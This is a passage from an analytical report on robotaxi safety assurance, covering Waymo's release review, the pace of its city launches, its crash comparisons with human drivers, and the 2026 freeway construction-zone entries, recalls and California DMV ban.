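A company could satisfy many of these requirements with a long document that does little to make its cars safer. In 2006, a British Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board, although the fleet had a recent safety case. An official review led by Charles Haddon-Cave found in 2009 that work on the safety case had suffered from a widespread assumption that the aircraft was safe anyway because it had flown successfully for 30 years. A robotaxi team whose cars have driven millions of miles safely on streets could make the same mistake by assuming they are safe on freeways.

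The form of a safety case may encourage this mistake. Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, has argued that people trying to show that a system is safe tend to look for evidence that supports their conclusion. In the freeway example, a team looking for reassurance could cite hundreds of successful detections at 100 metres and never ask whether 100 metres is enough. Linking every claim to evidence would not help if the team included only favourable evidence.

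UL 4600 partly answers this objection by requiring independent assessment as well as self-assessment. According to *Frequently Asked Questions for the ANSI/UL 4600 safety standard*, an unofficial guide by a principal contributor to the standard, experts within the development team make the substantive technical assessment. The independent assessor mainly audits whether the safety case is complete and traceable, and may work for the same company as the development team.

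Such an assessor could notice that a freeway claim rests on evidence for 45 mph streets. The assessor would have to examine the substance of the safety case more closely to find that engineers ran every detection test with freshly cleaned sensors, and the assessor's main task does not guarantee that closer look. Outsiders can't easily catch what the assessor misses, because the assessment report describes how far the company conforms to the standard but doesn't reveal what is in the safety case. Review by an approval authority under the UN rules would at least involve people from outside the company.

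Prompts and SPIs offer some further protection. A prompt can point the team to an unusual condition they would rather ignore, and an SPI can produce evidence that contradicts the safety case. A developer that claims its car detects stopped vehicles from at least 120 metres can record the distance of each freeway detection and investigate every shorter one. That record would omit vehicles the car never detected, so the developer would also need to look for those in recorded sensor data or near-collisions.

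## What is repeated for each new city

In November 2025, Waymo's robotaxis were fully open to the public in five metropolitan areas, according to Fast Company's *Waymo's robotaxi service goes fully autonomous in 5 more US cities* (2025). A year later they carried passengers in 15 cities. Waymo describes expanding to a new city as routine, and its published procedures show which assurance work its staff repeat each time.

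### Waymo's readiness review

Waymo's staff judge each release against the twelve criteria that Favarò and colleagues published. Each criterion covers one or more of three layers: the vehicle with its sensors and computers, the way it drives, and the service around it, including rider support, remote assistance and depots.

| Layers covered | Criteria |
|---|---|
| Driving only | Collision avoidance; predicted collision risk; impeded progress; compliance with road rules; interactions with vulnerable road users; high-severity situations |
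| Vehicle only | Cybersecurity |
| Vehicle and driving | Conservative severity estimates |
| All three | System safety; verification and validation; risk management; field safety |

Several of these criteria cover more than collisions. Under "impeded progress", reviewers compare the predicted rate of bad stops with a target and pay particular attention to stops near high-speed routes. For road rules, staff identify the laws that apply, turn them into testable requirements, and check how often the car breaks them. For vulnerable road users, reviewers gather every notable event involving a pedestrian, cyclist, scooter rider or motorcyclist, regardless of which criterion it was found under. Under "conservative severity", engineers rank each software bug by the worst harm it could plausibly cause. Under risk management, any risk still above "very low" after engineers try to reduce it becomes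 an escalated issue with a deadline. Field safety continues after launch, and its staff can suspend part or all of the service.

The context in which Waymo judges a release consists of the vehicle and operational configuration, the ODD, the intended locations and the size of the deployment. Eight of the twelve criteria descriptions mention context explicitly. The one for road rules does not, but the applicable law depends on the location. A new city therefore changes the context even when the car, the software and the ODD stay the same, and Waymo has to re-examine criteria that the same release has already met elsewhere.

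Everyone involved in the approval works for Waymo. Each criterion has an owner, who runs the method, proposes targets and writes a report on the release. A steering committee of senior technical and management staff reviews the reports and drafts a recommendation. The Safety Board then decides whether to approve the release. It also approves the targets before the evaluation begins, which should make it harder to change a target to fit a disappointing result. Separate staff write the safety case, and another internal reviewer checks it for bias.

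No criterion formally outranks the others, and reviewers combine the twelve results by judgement instead of adding them into one score. But Favarò and colleagues mention that a single event has blocked a whole deployment. Separate reviews cover whether the service can support the new release and whether staff are ready to manage incidents.

### Approval with limits

The Safety Board can approve a release with limits. Favarò and colleagues describe four ways to control the remaining risk:

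- leave an ODD attribute out of the release, such as denser fog;
- introduce the release gradually across the fleet and in each city;
- cap the total mileage of the fleet;
- decide how much of that mileage each city gets.

The last of these exists because the same ODD can carry different risks in two places. Favarò and colleagues give the example of a release approved for rain up to a certain intensity. City A and City B can receive different amounts of rain, and Waymo may be less certain about the weather in one of them.

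Suppose a car has one collision per million miles in ordinary weather and four per million in heavy rain, which its ODD allows. If heavy rain falls on 1% of the miles in City A and 10% in City B, the overall rates are 1.03 and 1.30 collisions per million miles. If the board split 10 million miles evenly between the cities, it could expect about 11.7 collisions. If it gave nine million miles to City A and one million to City B, it could expect about 10.6. The second split lowers the fleet's expected total, but a passenger in City B faces the same risk per mile under either.

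These limits allow Waymo to launch with less certainty than an unrestricted service would need. If a board is unsure how a release will behave in City B, it can ask for more testing or allow fewer miles, which is usually quicker. A short launch schedule could therefore mean the company had strong evidence, or that it accepted weaker evidence and kept the first fleet small.

Nobody outside Waymo can check whether Denver had to meet the same targets as Phoenix, because Favarò and colleagues publish no numerical targets. When they describe high-severity situations, they give the frequency threshold only as "X%". They argue that industry and regulators should agree on which measures to use before setting minimum values, which is reasonable for a standard that every company might have to meet.

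### From the first map to public service

Work in a new city begins with mapping and with specialists at the wheel. Digital Journal's *US robotaxi firm Waymo plans to launch in Germany* (2026) reports this for Waymo's next European location. The company announced the same first steps for Madrid, where it will operate under the Spanish traffic agency's testing framework (CNA's *Waymo to launch autonomous ride-hailing in Madrid next year* (2026)).

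Waymo then compares its driving in the city with "a proven baseline", according to its *Safe, Routine, Ready*. The comparison is meant to confirm that the car performs as well as it should and to reveal unusual local features. If necessary, engineers refine the software to handle these features, validate the changes on the road and in simulation, and include them in a regular release. Waymo does not publish the baseline, the measures it compares or how many miles it drives for the comparison.

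After that, the specialist leaves the car. The first passengers are Waymo employees, then selected members of the public. In *Waymo Hits Summer Break With Coast-to-Coast Expansion* (2026), CleanTechnica's Zachary Shahan wonders whether Waymo has staff in all these cities or sends people there to ride. If it sends them, the employee phase may be a fairly short final check by people who don't use the service as residents would.

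Public access also comes in stages. In February 2026, Waymo sent its first invitations in Dallas, Houston, San Antonio and Orlando to some of the people who had downloaded its app (Waymo's *Ready to Ride*, 2026). When it opened the Dallas service to everyone in August, some roads were still off limits. Waymo was still testing rider-only trips at Love Field airport and had not yet begun them on the city's freeways.

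Some of this work has to be done in full for every new city, but earlier experience can reduce the rest. The table is an inference from what each step involves.

| Step | What a later city needs |
|---|---|
| Mapping | All of it, for every street in the service area |
| Traffic law | A full check in a new state; mostly local rules in a familiar one |
| Driving with a specialist | New local miles, though perhaps fewer |
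| Comparison with the baseline | All of it, on local data |
| Refinement of the software | Only what earlier cities did not already require |
| Readiness review | A new decision, which may cover several cities at once |
| Employee and invited rides | All of it, on a small scale |
| Depots, remote support and emergency services | New facilities and local training, using existing procedures |
| Monitoring | Work that grows with the miles driven |

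Refinement can shrink the most from one city to the next. If engineers refined the software to handle an unusual junction in Austin, they may have nothing to do when they find the same kind of junction in Dallas. The comparison can shrink much less, because its purpose is to find out whether the new city differs from the others.

For example, Waymo might want to show with 95% confidence that some driving error happens no more than once in 20,000 miles. By the formula for a failure-free test, it would need to drive about 60,000 miles without the error in each new city, unless it gives credit for earlier evidence. Ten cars that each drive 100 miles a day would cover that distance in 60 days, and a hundred cars would cover it in six. The larger fleet could let Waymo launch almost two months sooner, but the amount of testing would be the same.

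### Eleven cities compared

The first day of testing is a poor starting point for comparing cities. One of Waymo's predecessors made a driverless trip in Austin in 2015, about ten years before Waymo opened its service there, but Waymo did not spend those ten years preparing the launch. San Francisco residents could ride with a safety driver from August 2021, seven months before employees rode without one. In Dallas, testing with safety drivers was under way by July 2025 (Dallas Innovates' *Waymo Robotaxis To Go Fully Autonomous in Dallas in ‘Coming Weeks’* (2025)), at least seven months before the first public riders.

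Rider-only driving gives a clearer starting date. Community Impact's *Waymo to launch fully autonomous driving in Houston, Dallas in coming weeks* (2025) reported that on 18 November 2025 Waymo began it in Miami and promised it in Dallas, Houston, San Antonio and Orlando within weeks. On 8 July 2026, Waymo announced that San Diego, Tampa, Denver and Las Vegas would soon follow. For cities marked "after" in the table, the intervals run from the announcement, so the actual intervals are somewhat shorter.

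| City | First rider-only driving | First public riders | Open to everyone | Months to first riders | Months to everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | October 2017 | November 2019 | October 2020 | 25 | 36 |
| San Francisco | March 2022 | Late 2022 | June 2024 | 9 at most | 27 |
| Los Angeles | Early 2023 | 2024 | November 2024 | About 12 | About 20 |
| Miami | 18 November 2025 | By February 2026 | 15 April 2026 | 3 at most | 5 |
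| Orlando | After 18 November 2025 | 24 February 2026 | 15 April 2026 | 3 | 5 |
| Dallas | After 18 November 2025 | 24 February 2026 | 4 August 2026 | 3 | 8.5 |
| Houston | After 18 November 2025 | 24 February 2026 | 20 August 2026 | 3 | 9 |
| San Antonio | After 18 November 2025 | 24 February 2026 | 14 October 2026 | 3 | 11 |
| San Diego | After 8 July 2026 | 1 September 2026 | 14 October 2026 | 2 | 3 |
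| Tampa | After 8 July 2026 | 1 September 2026 | 14 October 2026 | 2 | 3 |
| Las Vegas | After 8 July 2026 | 14 September 2026 | Not by 21 October 2026 | 2 | – |

The time from rider-only driving to the first public riders has fallen from about two years in Phoenix to about two months in the latest cities. Waymo began rider-only testing in downtown Detroit in early October 2026 (Kast and Grainer, 2026, *Driverless cars hit the streets of downtown Detroit*), but it had not yet opened the service to the public, so the interval there was not yet known.

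The time Waymo takes to open a city to everyone has fallen much less smoothly. Waymo carried its first riders in Orlando and San Antonio on the same day, but it opened to everyone 50 days later in Orlando and 232 days later in San Antonio. It could use the same software in both cities, and both had passed its review for public passengers. Local safety questions could explain the difference, but a shortage of cars, depots or support staff would explain it equally well.

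### Whether local differences are becoming fewer

Waymo claimed in *Safe, Routine, Ready* that the local nuances it has to teach its software "are becoming fewer with every city". The shorter intervals are consistent with this but are not strong evidence for it, because Waymo doesn't publish how many nuances it found in any city.

The launch dates are one reason for doubt. Dallas, Houston, San Antonio and Orlando probably needed different amounts of refinement, but all four received their first public riders on 24 February 2026. Denver, San Diego and Tampa likewise shared a date in September. Waymo seems to set one launch date for a group of cities and complete the local work before it, so the dates would not show whether one city needed twice as many refinements as another.

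The claim is still plausible for cities that resemble one another. Suppose there are 100 local features across the United States and each city has a random half of them. Engineers would find 50 new features in the first city, 25 in the second, and about three in the fifth. But if the sixth city were abroad and had 30 features that no American city shares, they would find more than 30 new features there, and the company could not have predicted this from the earlier decline.

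Falling numbers could be a result of Waymo entering the easier places first. The five cities it announced in November 2025 were all in Texas or Florida, and it already had a service in Austin. Colorado, Michigan, London and Tokyo are less similar to its older territory.

The definition of "local" also matters. Flooded roads and stopped school buses, both of which later led to recalls, occur in many cities, so they might never appear on a list of local nuances. A useful test would count the software changes each city required per 10,000 miles of supervised driving, using the same counting rules for every city. Waymo presumably has the data to do this.

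### Other reasons for faster launches

Waymo has far more money and cars than it had in Phoenix. It raised $16 billion in February 2026 (KSL's *Waymo to bring autonomous ride-hailing to Las Vegas*), and its weekly paid rides rose from about 50,000 in May 2024 to more than 500,000 in 2026 (UA.News' *Waymo opens robotaxi access to teens in six US cities*). A bigger company can put more test cars in each city and prepare several cities at once, which reduces the calendar time per city even if the work takes as many hours as before.

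Permits can shorten or lengthen the interval for reasons unrelated to the software. In Nevada, the state's transportation authority approved Waymo's application for paid rides in August 2026, about a month before the Las Vegas launch (Asianet Newsable's *Waymo Opens Robotaxi Service in Las Vegas*). Waymo had also hoped for a full service in London by September 2026, but it lacked a permit and the city's transport authority had not issued operating guidelines, so a launch is not expected before 2027 (Auto Express' *Waymo takes autonomous taxis off US motorways*, 2026). The delay may not reflect how difficult London's streets are to drive.

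The first service areas are also small. Las Vegas started with about 24 square miles and a few dozen cars, although its permit allows up to 1,000 in the first year, according to a Hindi-language report by ETV Bharat (2026). San Diego began with about 50 square miles and Nashville with about 60, according to UA.News' *Waymo to expand US robotaxi areas by nearly 250 square miles*, which cites the news site Electrek. Los Angeles had reached 210 square miles before its latest expansion. In late October 2026, Waymo added nearly 250 square miles across five existing markets in about a week. A company that opens a small area first can report a quick launch while leaving much of the mapping and local checking until later.

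Las Vegas was among the first markets where most of Waymo's cars were Ojais, a newer vehicle with a new generation of sensors and software. The new vehicle should have made recent launches like this one harder, but Waymo had already carried passengers in it in Phoenix, Los Angeles and San Francisco. Waymo still needed evidence about Las Vegas's streets, but it did not have to gather all its evidence about the vehicle there.

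Time to launch therefore does not measure assurance effort. Still, Waymo could not have opened nine cities between February and September 2026 if each one had required it to repeat the whole Phoenix programme with similar resources.

### Crash results after launch

Once the cars are on the road, their crash record can show whether the judgement before launch was right. Waymo's latest comparison, published on 24 September 2026, covers more than 270 million rider-only miles up to the end of June and includes Atlanta, Austin, Los Angeles, Phoenix and San Francisco.

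| Type of crash | Reduction compared with human drivers |
|---|---|
| Serious injury or worse | 95% |
| Any injury | 82% |
| Injury to a pedestrian | 93% |
| Injury to a cyclist | 86% |
| Injury to a motorcyclist | 82% |

The comparison counts crashes regardless of fault. Waymo estimates that its cars were in 841 fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have been over the same distance, an 82% reduction. This implies that Waymo had about 185 such crashes and human drivers would have had about 1,026. A modest error in the human benchmark would not remove a difference this large.

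Waymo produced the analysis itself. In remarks that Waymo quoted, Carol Flannagan, a transport researcher at the University of Michigan, said the consistency between locations strengthened the previous edition's conclusions and that its methods took the problem of fair comparison seriously. Her remarks give the method some outside support, but they are not a separate calculation.

The Los Angeles Times independently reviewed part of the record, the crash reports that companies must file with the federal road safety regulator, for *Waymo expands to Torrance, Manhattan Beach and other corners of L.A. County* (2026). Crashes involving Waymo cars in Los Angeles County tripled in 2025. About 80% of those reported in 2026 caused no apparent injury, and fewer than 1% caused a suspected serious one. The newspaper noted that Waymo has reported fewer crashes per million miles each year since 2023.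 The total can rise while the rate falls because the fleet drives so much more.

The September announcement gives only pooled percentages for the five areas, so it doesn't show how the cars performed in any particular new city. In June, Waymo had reported separate figures for Atlanta, where its cars had 94% fewer airbag crashes and 86% fewer injury crashes than human drivers over 5.4 million miles. Both differences were statistically significant. These results are good evidence that the earlier results can carry over to a new place.

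The Atlanta result for serious injuries is much weaker. Human drivers would have had about 1.2 serious crashes over that distance, and Waymo had none. If its cars were as dangerous as human drivers, they would still have about a 30% chance (e^(−1.2)) of having no serious crashes. Waymo would need about 13.5 million miles without a serious crash to show at 95% confidence that its cars are safer, two and a half times as far as they had driven.

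Pooling can also hide a poor result in a small market. Atlanta supplied about 2.5% of the 220 million miles in the June analysis. If its injury rate had only matched that of human drivers, while the rate in the other four areas was 82% lower, the pooled rate would still have been about 80% lower.

The comparison excludes the ten newer cities. Waymo needs time to accumulate enough miles in Houston, Denver and Las Vegas, so the public has the least evidence about the places where Waymo has the least experience. Small fleets put fewer people at risk during this period, but they also take longer to produce that evidence.

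### Faster and slower operators

Three companies have launched paid robotaxi rides in Las Vegas, so their progress can be compared within one city. Motional, a developer backed by Hyundai, began a monitored trial there with Uber in 2022. It later paused to redesign its driving technology around large AI models, and did not launch paid rides without a driver until 2 December 2026 (BOL News' *Hyundai-backed Motional launches its first driverless Uber robotaxi service in Las Vegas*). The service has about 24 vehicles, covers the Strip and nearby shopping districts, and does not use highways. Amazon's Zoox had started charging for rides in the city in August, and Waymo followed in September.

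Motional therefore took roughly four years in Las Vegas, where Waymo needed about two months between announcing rider-only driving and carrying the public. The streets were much the same for both companies, so they cannot explain the difference. Motional had recorded more than a million self-driving miles there, including miles with a monitor on board, but its redesign presumably made much of the older evidence less useful. Waymo arrived with a mature system and hundreds of millions of miles driven elsewhere.

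Tesla has added cities quickly with far less driving than Waymo. It began a limited service in Austin in June 2025, and by November 2026 it was running cars without a supervisor in eight cities in Texas and Florida. By October 2026 those cars had covered about 3.3 million unsupervised miles, less than Waymo drives in a week. That is an average of about 410,000 miles per city.

So few miles provide almost no evidence about serious injuries. At the human rate that Waymo used for Atlanta, about one serious crash per 4.5 million miles, ordinary drivers would be expected to have 0.7 serious crashes over Tesla's whole distance. A fleet no safer than they are would have about a 48% chance of having none. Tesla may have good evidence from simulation or from supervised driving in customers' cars, but the number of cities on its map does not show that it has done as much assurance as Waymo.

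A robotaxi company's expansion can reverse quickly. Cruise, formerly General Motors' robotaxi company, was adding cities in 2023 when one of its cars in San Francisco struck a pedestrian whom another vehicle had knocked into its path, then dragged her about 20 feet as it tried to pull over. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits, and within days the company stopped driverless operation in every city. Its cars elsewhere ran similar software, so the crash raised doubts about all of them. The same happened on a smaller scale in November 2026, when California barred Waymo from the state's freeways and the company suspended freeway rides nationwide.

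## Waymo's freeway service, 2025–2026

California's order of November 2026 interrupted Waymo's first attempt to add a new road type to its public service. Waymo had opened freeways in cities where its cars already drove the streets every day, so the case nearly isolates the effect of adding one condition.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| January 2024 | Driverless freeway trips with employees begin in Phoenix |
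| Mid-November 2025 | First public riders, in Phoenix, Los Angeles and the San Francisco Bay Area |
| 11 and 19 April 2026 | Six entries into closed freeway ramps in Phoenix |
| 18 May | Seven cars enter closed lanes in the Bay Area |
| 19 May | Waymo stops all freeway driving |
| 16–29 June | Cars receive new software under recall 26E035 |
| Late July | Public freeway rides return |
| 1 October – 9 November | Eleven more entries into closed lanes |
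| 11 November | California bars driverless Waymos from freeways; Waymo suspends freeway rides in every market |
| 19 November | Waymo files recall 26E086 |

### Preparation and launch

Waymo took about 22 months to go from its first driverless freeway trips with employees to offering freeway trips to the public. That is close to the 25 months the same step took in Phoenix, when Waymo was new to the business, and much longer than the roughly three months it took in the cities where Waymo first carried the public in early 2026.

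Months are a rough measure of effort, as they were for cities, because Waymo may have chosen to use its cars and staff in new cities during that period. It reported preparing for freeways on public roads, on closed courses and in simulation. Its public account doesn't break down the test miles by condition, so outsiders can't tell how many lane closures the cars had encountered before the launch.

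Waymo told FOX 11, for *Driverless Waymo taxis begin operating on Los Angeles freeways*, that it was gradually offering freeway trips to more riders, with no limits on which freeway routes its cars could take in its Los Angeles area. One early passenger, Harry Campbell of The Driverless Digest, found that his car kept mostly to the right-hand lanes and never exceeded the 65 mph limit. Starting with a small group of riders keeps mileage low but does little to limit the conditions the cars face, because a car that may use any freeway in the area can meet any kind of closure found there.

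### The entries of April and May

Waymo described the spring events in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), the form on which a manufacturer notifies the American regulator of a defect. On 11 April a Waymo car in Phoenix failed to recognise signs closing a freeway ramp and drove past them into a construction zone. Five similar events followed on 19 April. The company's Field Safety Committee began its review the next day and restricted freeway driving until Waymo had improved how its cars detected and responded to closures. The restriction covered only Phoenix, according to The American Bazaar's *Waymo recalls nearly 4000 robotaxis over risk of entering highway construction zones* (2026).

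The ramp closures in Phoenix were planned in advance, and a company that knew their times and locations could have routed its cars elsewhere. The events were therefore partly a failure of operations, as well as a failure to read signs.

In the Bay Area on 18 May, seven cars entered lanes with active construction by driving between the cones that closed the lane beside them. Waymo says the software wrongly prioritised avoiding other freeway hazards and/or failed to recognise the construction zone. It does not say how many of the seven cars each cause applies to. Better detection would help a car that mistook the cones for stray objects, but not one that recognised the closure and entered it to avoid another hazard.

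Elliot Slade, a passenger in May, described his car making such an entry to CBS News for *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*. He said there were construction signs and lights, and police in the distance, "and it sped up". This is one frightened passenger's recollection, but it fits the defect described in the filing, that a car may enter a freeway construction zone and drive through it at speed.

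All 13 entries fell on three days. Cars that run the same software will tend to make the same mistake at the same closure, so a single unfamiliar arrangement of cones can produce several failures in one night. The formula for failure-free miles assumes that failures are independent, which is badly wrong here. The 13 entries may amount to only three or four independent pieces of evidence. A long period without failures is also weaker evidence than its mileage suggests, because the fleet may not yet have encountered a closure that the software handles badly.

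### The first recall and the return in summer

Waymo's Safety Board reviewed the problem on 1 June, asked for more information, and decided on a recall a week later. The recall covered 3,871 cars with Waymo's fifth-generation ADS. According to Waymo, they differed from the cars it left out only in that they could drive on freeways without a human driver. The ODD therefore determined which cars were considered defective, because a car confined to city streets could not show the defect even if its software would have failed on a freeway.

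NHTSA published two versions of the filing. In the first, dated 17 June, Waymo promised software improvements and "additional operational protocols" but had no finished remedy to describe. In the amended version of 2 July it listed what it had changed:

- better recognition of freeway construction zones;
- higher priority for construction zones relative to other freeway hazards;
- lower speed when the car detects that it may be in such a zone, and a better response to emergency vehicles there;
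- operational changes to identify planned works and keep cars out of them;
- more scope for remote assistance once a car has entered.

The first two changes address the two stated causes, and the fourth addresses the problem in Phoenix. Some cars will still get in, and the other changes are meant to make that less dangerous.

Waymo wrote in the amended filing that it "began to resume freeway operations" on 25 June, four days before the last cars received the new software. Holt (2026) reported the return more than a month later, on 29 July, in *Waymos are starting to run on freeways again*. The next day Barmann (2026), in *Waymos Set to Return to SF Freeways Following Mishaps, Recall*, expected cars on Bay Area freeways "in the coming days", while KSTE's *Waymo Resumes Freeway Operations After Software Fix* (2026) listed Phoenix, San Francisco and Los Angeles as cities where freeway service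 was already resuming.

The dates are compatible if "freeway operations" includes driving without paying passengers. A staged return would plausibly begin with specialists and employees, as a launch in a new city does. If so, the company took 37 days to get any cars back on freeways and 71 days to bring back public riders, and it would have spent the 34 days in between checking the remedy on the road. The filing does not define the term, so this is an inference.

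### Eleven more entries in autumn

The summer remedy did not end the problem. Waymo had opened freeways in Miami in May, shortly before the first suspension, and it opened them in Austin in September. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that Waymo's cars entered closed freeway lanes eight times between 1 October and 6 November, and three more times on 9 November. Every car capable of driverless operation had received the remedy by 29 June, so these cars had it unless Waymo later removed it.

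On 6 November Waymo had tried to narrow the service by updating its approved scope of operation to reduce the cars' exposure to closed freeway lanes, according to Boursorama's *Waymo explique que ce rappel fait suite à 11 nouveaux incidents*, a translated Reuters story about the recall filing. The three entries of 9 November came after this change.

Accounts of the November events disagree about dates. Kelety (2026), in *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California*, cites California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) as saying that three Waymos drove into a construction zone on 5 November. Other reports place the closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame. KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*, published on 17 November, dates the Burlingame event to "last week", which fits Waymo's date of 9 November better than the DMV's. Perhaps the DMV and Waymo date the same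 event differently, or perhaps three cars entered closed lanes on each of two days and the earlier three are among Waymo's eight. The total is eleven either way. Waymo narrowed its scope between the two dates, so the narrower scope failed to prevent the Burlingame event only if that event happened on the 9th.

The DMV's other reason for acting was an event on Interstate 280 in San Francisco on 6 November. Highway patrol cars were conducting a traffic break, in which police slow all the traffic behind them. A Waymo tried to get past and moved briefly onto the shoulder, and an officer swerved in front of it to slow it down.

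The DMV restricted Waymo's permits on 11 November, finding that its driverless freeway operations "pose an imminent hazard to public safety" because its vehicles had repeatedly entered zones where workers and equipment were present. Waymo suspended freeway rides the same day in all the markets that had them. *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026) reports that these were five of Waymo's 13 operating areas. Neither step became public until 17 November.

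Recall 26E086 followed two days later. It covers 4,488 cars, 617 more than the June recall, and includes the sixth-generation ADS as well as the fifth. On the same day, Waymo filed a separate recall about officers' hand signals at intersections, for which it already had a remedy. It had no remedy for closed freeway lanes and was keeping its cars off freeways as an interim measure. Both were still true on 30 November. At the start of December, FOX 13's *Waymo expands driverless rides to teens in Tampa, other U.S. cities* mentioned the withdrawal from freeways but no return.

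### How California ties a permit to an ODD

California issues separate permits for testing with a driver, testing without one, and deployment. An applicant for a deployment permit must state its cars' ODD and certify that they cannot drive themselves outside it. The state's original deployment rules, from 2018, also require applicants to disclose conditions their cars cannot handle reliably, such as construction zones. To add roads or territory, a company must get the DMV to amend its permit, as Waymo did in 2025.

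Under the April 2026 rules, the DMV can also restrict part of a permitted service without suspending the permit. It used that power to add a freeway restriction to Waymo's deployment permit (Potter, 2026, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*). *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026) reports that the order also covers the driverless-testing permit. Unlike Cruise in 2023, Waymo kept its permission to drive on surface streets.

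The DMV's ban on freeways can be enforced even when the software's judgement of cones is in doubt, because a map shows reliably whether a road is a freeway. The ban might seem too broad, since the evidence concerned closures and patrol cars and most freeway miles have neither, but a car that does not recognise a construction zone cannot obey a narrower rule to stay out of one. Waymo's change of 6 November probably had a similar weakness, since a company can avoid only the closures it knows about.

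To have the restriction lifted, Waymo must show that its driverless cars can detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other roadway situations. This is a broader requirement than fixing what led cars to enter closed lanes eleven times. Under the order, Waymo also can't gather evidence from driverless freeway driving in California. It still tests on freeways with specialists behind the wheel. But a specialist who sees cones ahead should take over before the car reaches them, so engineers have to simulate what the car would have done, and the result depends on how realistic the simulation is.

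### Why the evidence from streets did not carry over

Waymo's cars had met roadworks on city streets for years before they carried the public on freeways, and a developer could reasonably have counted that experience as evidence of how the cars handle cones, signs and closed lanes. Infobae's *Waymo retira 4.500 robotaxis en EE. UU* (2026) gives three general reasons why roadworks are hard for any Level 4 car: the road no longer matches the map, cones get moved, and remote staff cannot always respond to sudden changes at high speed. The first two also apply on streets, but on a freeway the car has less time and space to correct a mistake.

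With the half-second response and dry-road braking used earlier, a car stops in about 13 metres from 25 mph and 67 metres from 65 mph. Under US federal guidance, the gap in feet between cones along a closed lane can be up to twice the speed limit in mph, which is about 15 metres on a 25 mph street and 40 metres on a 65 mph freeway. At those spacings, a car that recognises the closure as it passes one cone can stop before the next on the street, but passes at least one more on the freeway. The wider gaps might also make the closure harder to recognise, since cones 40 metres apart look less like a barrier.

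Remote assistance also becomes less useful at higher speeds. If a remote worker takes ten seconds to understand the scene and reply, a car that cannot safely stop to wait travels 290 metres at 65 mph, compared with 112 metres at 25 mph.

Competing hazards probably matter most, because Waymo names them as a cause. Imagine software that chooses between staying in its lane, where another vehicle is too close, and moving into the coned-off lane. Let *h* be the expected harm of staying, *p* the probability the software assigns to the lane being closed, and *c* the expected harm of entering a lane that really is closed. If it counts no other harm in moving over, the software enters the lane when

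*p* × *c* < *h*

Waymo does not publish how its software makes such decisions, and the numbers in this example are invented. Let *h* be 1 and *c* be 5. On a city street, with cones close together and plenty of time to observe them, *p* might be 0.9. The expected harm of entering is then 4.5, which is more than *h*, so the car stays in its lane. On a freeway *p* might be only 0.15, which lowers the expected harm to 0.75, so the car goes between the cones. The two stated causes can therefore combine, because when detection is weak, a smaller competing hazard is enough to send the car into the closed area. Doubling *p* through better recognition, or doubling *c* through higher priority, would raise the expected harm on the freeway to 1.5 and keep the car in its lane.

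On a street, the software can normally brake until a conflict has passed, so it may seldom have to choose between getting too close to another vehicle and entering a closed lane. Years of good results on streets would then be little evidence of how it makes that choice.

Software tuned to detect construction zones more readily will sometimes mistake an open freeway for one and slow the car with fast traffic behind it. Engineers who make this change therefore also have to retest the car on ordinary stretches of freeway where it previously had no problems.

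In Phoenix, a freeway and a ramp closed by signs were apparently enough to cause a driving failure. Any Bay Area entries caused by wrong priorities also required a third condition, another hazard nearby. Pairwise tests would have combined a freeway with a lane closure at least once, but might never have included all three conditions together.

The traffic break on Interstate 280, in which a patrol car held back several lanes of moving traffic, has no close equivalent in city driving, so street driving had produced almost no evidence about it. A developer can find such gaps by asking what happens on freeways but never on streets. The gap in evidence about closed lanes is easier to miss because they occur in both places under the same name.

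### What the absence of collisions shows

Waymo told reporters that the encounters on US Route 101 did not "involve any injuries or collisions", and The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* reports the same assurance for all the events behind the November recall. This offers some reassurance about the software that avoids people and vehicles, which is partly separate from whatever recognises a closure and may have kept working after the cars were in the wrong lane.

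Eleven entries are too few to show how well that second layer works. If one entry in 20 ended in a collision, there would still be a 57% chance of seeing none in eleven. At 95% confidence, the eleven entries show only that fewer than about 24% of entries lead to a collision, and that calculation treats the entries as independent, which makes the evidence look stronger than it is. Eleven entries in 40 days is about 100 a year, so at one collision in 20 the fleet would have five a year in places where people are working on foot beside the traffic.

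Waymo's wider safety record does not settle the matter either. Its comparison with human drivers covers miles up to the end of June 2026, before the autumn entries. The published percentages also do not separate freeways from streets, so they could hide a weakness at lane closures, just as a pooled claim can hide one in snow. The DMV was judging the hazard to road workers, and a low average over hundreds of millions of miles is very little evidence about that hazard.

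### Costs before and after the launch

Waymo's visible effort before the launch was 22 months of testing. The effort since then includes two recalls, a software remedy that proved insufficient, renewed testing with specialists in the car, and the evidence that the DMV now requires. Waymo also lost service time. By 30 November 2026, freeway rides in the three original markets had been suspended for about 90 of the roughly 380 days since the launch, or nearly a quarter of the time. Passengers, police officers and road crews also bore part of the burden, which no assurance budget includes.

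Testing more closures before the launch might have taken less time than the three months without freeway service. Engineers would need about 3,000 closures without a failure to show with 95% confidence that a car mishandles fewer than one in 1,000. At six passes an hour on a closed course, that is 500 hours of driving. Construction zones are also familiar to every driver, unlike the surprises Koopman expects in the heavy tail. But 3,000 passes through one arrangement of cones would test only that arrangement, so testers would have to vary the spacing, signs, lighting and traffic without knowing which of them matters.

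Waymo told Engadget that the November recalls were "standard steps" in refining its technology "as we scale to more complex driving environments" (*Waymo recalls robotaxis after they drove into closed freeway lanes*). This is partly reasonable, since a fleet in service meets more closures than any test programme could stage, and the company withdrew from freeways within a day of the Bay Area events. But the argument fits the spring events better than the autumn ones, because by June Waymo knew which condition was causing trouble and had named two causes. It also had several weeks to check the remedy before public freeway service resumed. The company attributes the later entries into closed lanes to "unusual circumstances". If that is right, its tests of the remedy covered too narrow a range of closures, and it will have to show the DMV tests covering a wider range.

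## Floods, snow and school buses

Weather and traffic rules can add assurance work even on streets where a company's cars already drive every day. Waymo recalled its cars in December 2025 because some drove past stopped school buses, and again in May 2026 because one drove into a flood. It has also spent years preparing for snow. Any driver is familiar with floods, snow and school buses, so the difficulty was finding out how the cars would behave around them.

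### Flood water in San Antonio

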